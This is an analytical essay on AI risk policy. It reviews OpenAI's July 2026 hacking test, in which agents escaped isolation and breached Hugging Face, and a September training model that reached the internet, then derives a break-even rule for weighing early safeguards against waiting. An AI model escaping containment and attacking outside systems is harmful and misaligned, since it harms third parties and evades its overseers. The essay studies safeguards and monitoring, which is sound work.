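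These warnings were evidence about the models at the time, and acting on them required no prediction. A Critical label might have made the staff stop the test sooner, but a clear rule about when to stop would have been just as effective. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

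OpenAI believes the safeguards already protecting its products in July would have prevented the incident if it had applied them to the test. In a test it built afterwards, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI also replayed some of the July activity through its automatic reviewer, which would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

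This evidence only partly supports the claim. OpenAI ran these checks when it already knew what had gone wrong, and a replay cannot show what the agents would have tried next if something had stopped them. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when a test involves many runs. If agents would otherwise have attacked something outside the test in one run in ten, the reduction would lower that to one in 1,000. Across 898 independent runs, one for each task, the chance of at least one attack would still be 59%.

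OpenAI also could not have used every product safeguard. It had reduced the model's refusals because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. Monitoring would not have interfered with the test, since staff can watch a model's reasoning without changing what it can do. The most convincing version of the claim is therefore that monitors would have caught the break-in, and OpenAI could have switched them on regardless of how it classified the model.

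Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in a replay, the newer, expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration. The same monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. One case is a small sample, but it is better evidence than a replay because nobody knew beforehand what the model would do.

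The September escape also showed that the stronger isolation could fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that a company should not rely on isolation alone, and describes a safety review that a model must now pass before moving from research to staff use, and again before release.

### The evidence dilemma and the case for waiting

Governments face the same choice with less information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI's capabilities change quickly, but good evidence about the risks and about which safeguards work arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

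A government facing this dilemma can also pay for better evidence, or require companies to produce it, instead of only choosing between acting early and waiting for proof. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy" in their report for California because the science of testing AI is still immature. For example, requiring companies to report break-ins is useful even if the models turn out less dangerous than people feared.

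The best-developed case for waiting concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and others, sets out this approach. It compares open-weight models with existing tools such as web search, and finds that research at the time had not established the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models for signs of danger but not to restrict them yet.

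Advocates of waiting reasonably insist on comparing what people can do with a model to what they could do without it. If a model gives a criminal only instructions that are already in a library book, restricting it burdens other users without protecting anyone. OpenAI's framework similarly covers a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not have caused the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.

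The choice of baseline affects how much risk a release appears to add. If ten companies release equally dangerous models one after another, and each compares its model with those already available, only the first appears to add much risk. The other nine can say that theirs make no difference. A fixed baseline such as 2021 prevents this. OpenAI nevertheless reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

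People who want policy to rest on *demonstrated* marginal risk are making two demands: that regulators count only the harm a model would add beyond what existing tools already make possible, and that someone prove this harm before regulators act. The first demand is sensible, but it doesn't support the second. A model with only a 10% chance of adding a danger may still justify precautions if the danger is large enough. How high the chance must be depends on how much harm would result from restricting a safe model and from failing to restrict a dangerous one.

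### A rule for weighing the two errors

Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous property or will acquire it during the period considered. Let *C* be the loss from safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *M* the extra loss if the property appears when the safeguards are not in place.

| | The property is or will be present | It is not and will not be |
|---|---|---|
| Act early | No extra loss | C |
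| Wait | M | No extra loss |

The table counts no loss for safeguards that turn out to be necessary, because the company would have had to pay for them anyway. Acting early therefore costs (1 − *p*)C on average, and waiting costs *p*M. Acting early is better when

*p*M > (1 − *p*)C, which is the same as *p* > C / (C + M).

Suppose safeguards would cost $20 million if they proved needless. If leaving a dangerous system unguarded would cost an extra $980 million, the break-even probability of danger is 20/1,000, or 2%. If it would cost an extra $80 million, the break-even probability is 20/100, or 20%. A company that puts the probability at 5% should act in the first case, because waiting would cost $49 million on average and acting $19 million. It should wait in the second case, because waiting would cost $4 million on average and acting would still cost $19 million.

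By the same formula, a company that waits for proof and acts only when it is 95% sure is treating needless safeguards as 19 times as bad as an unguarded danger. That could be true of a minor fault in a valuable product, but it is very hard to believe of a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

M is usually much smaller than the worst harm the model could do, because a dangerous model may never hurt anyone. If an unguarded model had a one-in-200 chance of causing $196 billion in harm, M would be $980 million. M should also exclude harm that people could cause just as easily without the model, as the marginal-risk argument implies.

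M also depends on lead time. If a company would notice the property immediately and could install safeguards before anyone exploited it, waiting would do almost no harm. If safeguards take months to install, M includes the harm that might happen in those months, so the company needs a wider safety margin.

The formula assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only a fraction *e* of the loss, the break-even probability becomes C / (C + *e*M), so less effective safeguards are justified only when the danger is more probable. If they prevent half the loss, the two break-even probabilities rise from 2% to about 4% and from 20% to 33%.

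### Tests, temporary measures and partial safeguards

A company usually has options between full safeguards and none, such as testing the model first. Suppose it puts the probability at 10% and M at $80 million. Without more information it should wait, at an average cost of $8 million. Now suppose a $1 million test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the company installs safeguards only when the test flags a model, the average cost falls to $2.7 million, made up of $1 million for the test, $0.9 million for false alarms and $0.8 million for misses.

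The test is worth buying only if some result would change the decision. With M at $980 million and a probability of 10%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1.2%, below the 2% break-even, so the company can do without the safeguards. If the probability starts at 20%, a clean result lowers it only to about 2.6%, so the company should install the safeguards whatever the result, and the $1 million test would not help with this decision. This assumes that testing is safe, which it was not in July 2026.

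Temporary measures are most valuable when the alternative is irreversible. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Withholding them needlessly for a year would cost $20 million, and M is $80 million, so the company would need a probability of harm above 20% to justify the full year. But if one month of testing would settle the question, a needless delay would cost only about $1.7 million, and a probability of about 2% would justify it.

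By contrast, if the company runs the model on its own servers and could prevent three quarters of the loss by cutting off access at the first sign of trouble, M falls to $20 million. Installing the $20 million safeguards beforehand would then be justified only if the probability of harm were above 50%. The same model can therefore warrant stricter treatment when a company plans to publish its weights than when it plans to sell access.

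A partial safeguard can be worth using at a much lower probability of harm than the full set. Suppose monitoring alone costs $4 million and prevents 70% of the loss, while full safeguards cost $20 million and prevent all of it. The cheapest choice on average depends on the probability of harm as follows.

| Extra loss without safeguards | Wait | Monitoring only | Full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
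| $80 million | Below 6.7% | 6.7% to 40% | Above 40% |
| $980 million | Below 0.6% | 0.6% to 5.2% | Above 5.2% |

With monitoring available as a cheaper option, the company should act sooner, at 6.7% instead of 20% in the first case. It should also wait longer before imposing the full safeguards, because monitoring already prevents most of the loss. OpenAI could have made this kind of choice in June 2026. It could have justified monitoring a hacking test without being confident that its internal model was Critical, especially after its staff had seen agents reaching the internet.

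A company should also apply the rule to each measure separately. For a ban on running the half-trained model in a sealed network, M is close to zero, because that copy cannot yet hack. A forecast about the finished model therefore cannot justify the ban, even if it easily justifies guarding the weights.

### When the possible loss is enormous

The rule seems to go wrong when M is very large. Someone who values the loss from human extinction at $1,000 trillion could use the rule to justify spending $20 million on safeguards even if the probability of extinction were one in 50 million. Almost any model would meet that threshold, and perhaps much ordinary software would too.

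One problem is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities. Forecasters who misjudge a single year's progress in hacking cannot distinguish one chance in 50 million from one in 50 billion. At that level, the size of M almost entirely determines the answer, and the evidence about the model hardly affects it.

C also grows when a company or regulator applies the rule consistently. Safeguards for 1,000 harmless models would cost $20 billion, not counting the useful work they blocked or the warnings that people might learn to ignore. Some of that work, such as repairing hospital software before criminals attack it, could prevent disasters. Anyone who counts the remote catastrophes that safeguards might prevent must also count those they might allow by blocking such work. The safeguards also have to reduce the danger in question, and it is hard to say what would reduce a danger that nobody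 can describe.

OpenAI's framework covers a danger only if somebody can identify a plausible way for it to cause severe harm and tests can track it. This requirement excludes invented catastrophes, but also real dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which is a serious weakness in a field where models have often surprised their developers.

These replies do not fully answer the objection. If the loss is enormous and the evidence puts its probability at a few per cent, the rule requires expensive precautions, and people who dislike that conclusion have to show that one of the numbers is wrong. The rule is unreliable when no evidence supports the probability. In that case, a company would do better to spend its money on finding out more, or on dangers it has better reason to expect.

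### Choosing the numbers to suit the answer

A company that wants to release a model can assume that M is $80 million, and a critic can assume that it is $980 million. If the probability of harm is 10%, the company will decide to wait and the critic will want it to act. Both have followed the rule correctly, but the arithmetic may make them look more objective than they are.

The company and the critic can at least find out what they disagree about. With C at $20 million and a probability of 10%, the two errors have the same expected cost when M is $180 million, so the company and the critic need to agree only on whether the loss would be above or below that figure. If every plausible estimate falls on one side, the choice is easy even with rough numbers. If the estimates fall on both sides, the calculation has not settled the matter, and the company should admit that.

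A company can also write down its estimates before it sees the test results, which makes them harder to adjust afterwards. People can later check its probabilities against what happened, although a successful precaution may leave nothing to observe.

Who chooses M matters more. The company pays most of C, while other people may suffer most of the loss. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. If a company expects to bear only a tenth of a $980 million loss, it will count $98 million, and its break-even will rise from 2% to 17%. It could be honest about the evidence and still wait far too long. This is a good reason for a regulator, or another body that represents the people at risk, to set M or at least review it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees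 the decision.

### Treating a model as hazardous without saying that it is

If the probability is 3%, M is $980 million and the only alternative is to wait, the rule favours full safeguards. There is still a 97% chance that the model neither has the dangerous property nor will acquire it. If a company announced "this model is dangerous" every time the rule favoured safeguards at that probability, it would be wrong at least 97 times in 100, even though each decision to use them was sensible.

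C and M describe consequences and are not evidence of what a model can do. If the same model moves from an office to a power station, M may rise from $80 million to $980 million, and a company that was right to wait should now act, even though the model's abilities have not changed. Similarly, a company that reasonably waits at a probability of 15% has not shown that its model is safe, and should not tell its customers that it is.

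A present-tense claim is even less justified when *p* is a forecast, but OpenAI's framework states that models that have reached Critical capability, or that forecasters expect to reach it, "present severe dangers and should be treated with extreme caution". A forecast alone can justify extreme caution, but the claim that a model presents severe dangers needs evidence about the model as it is now.
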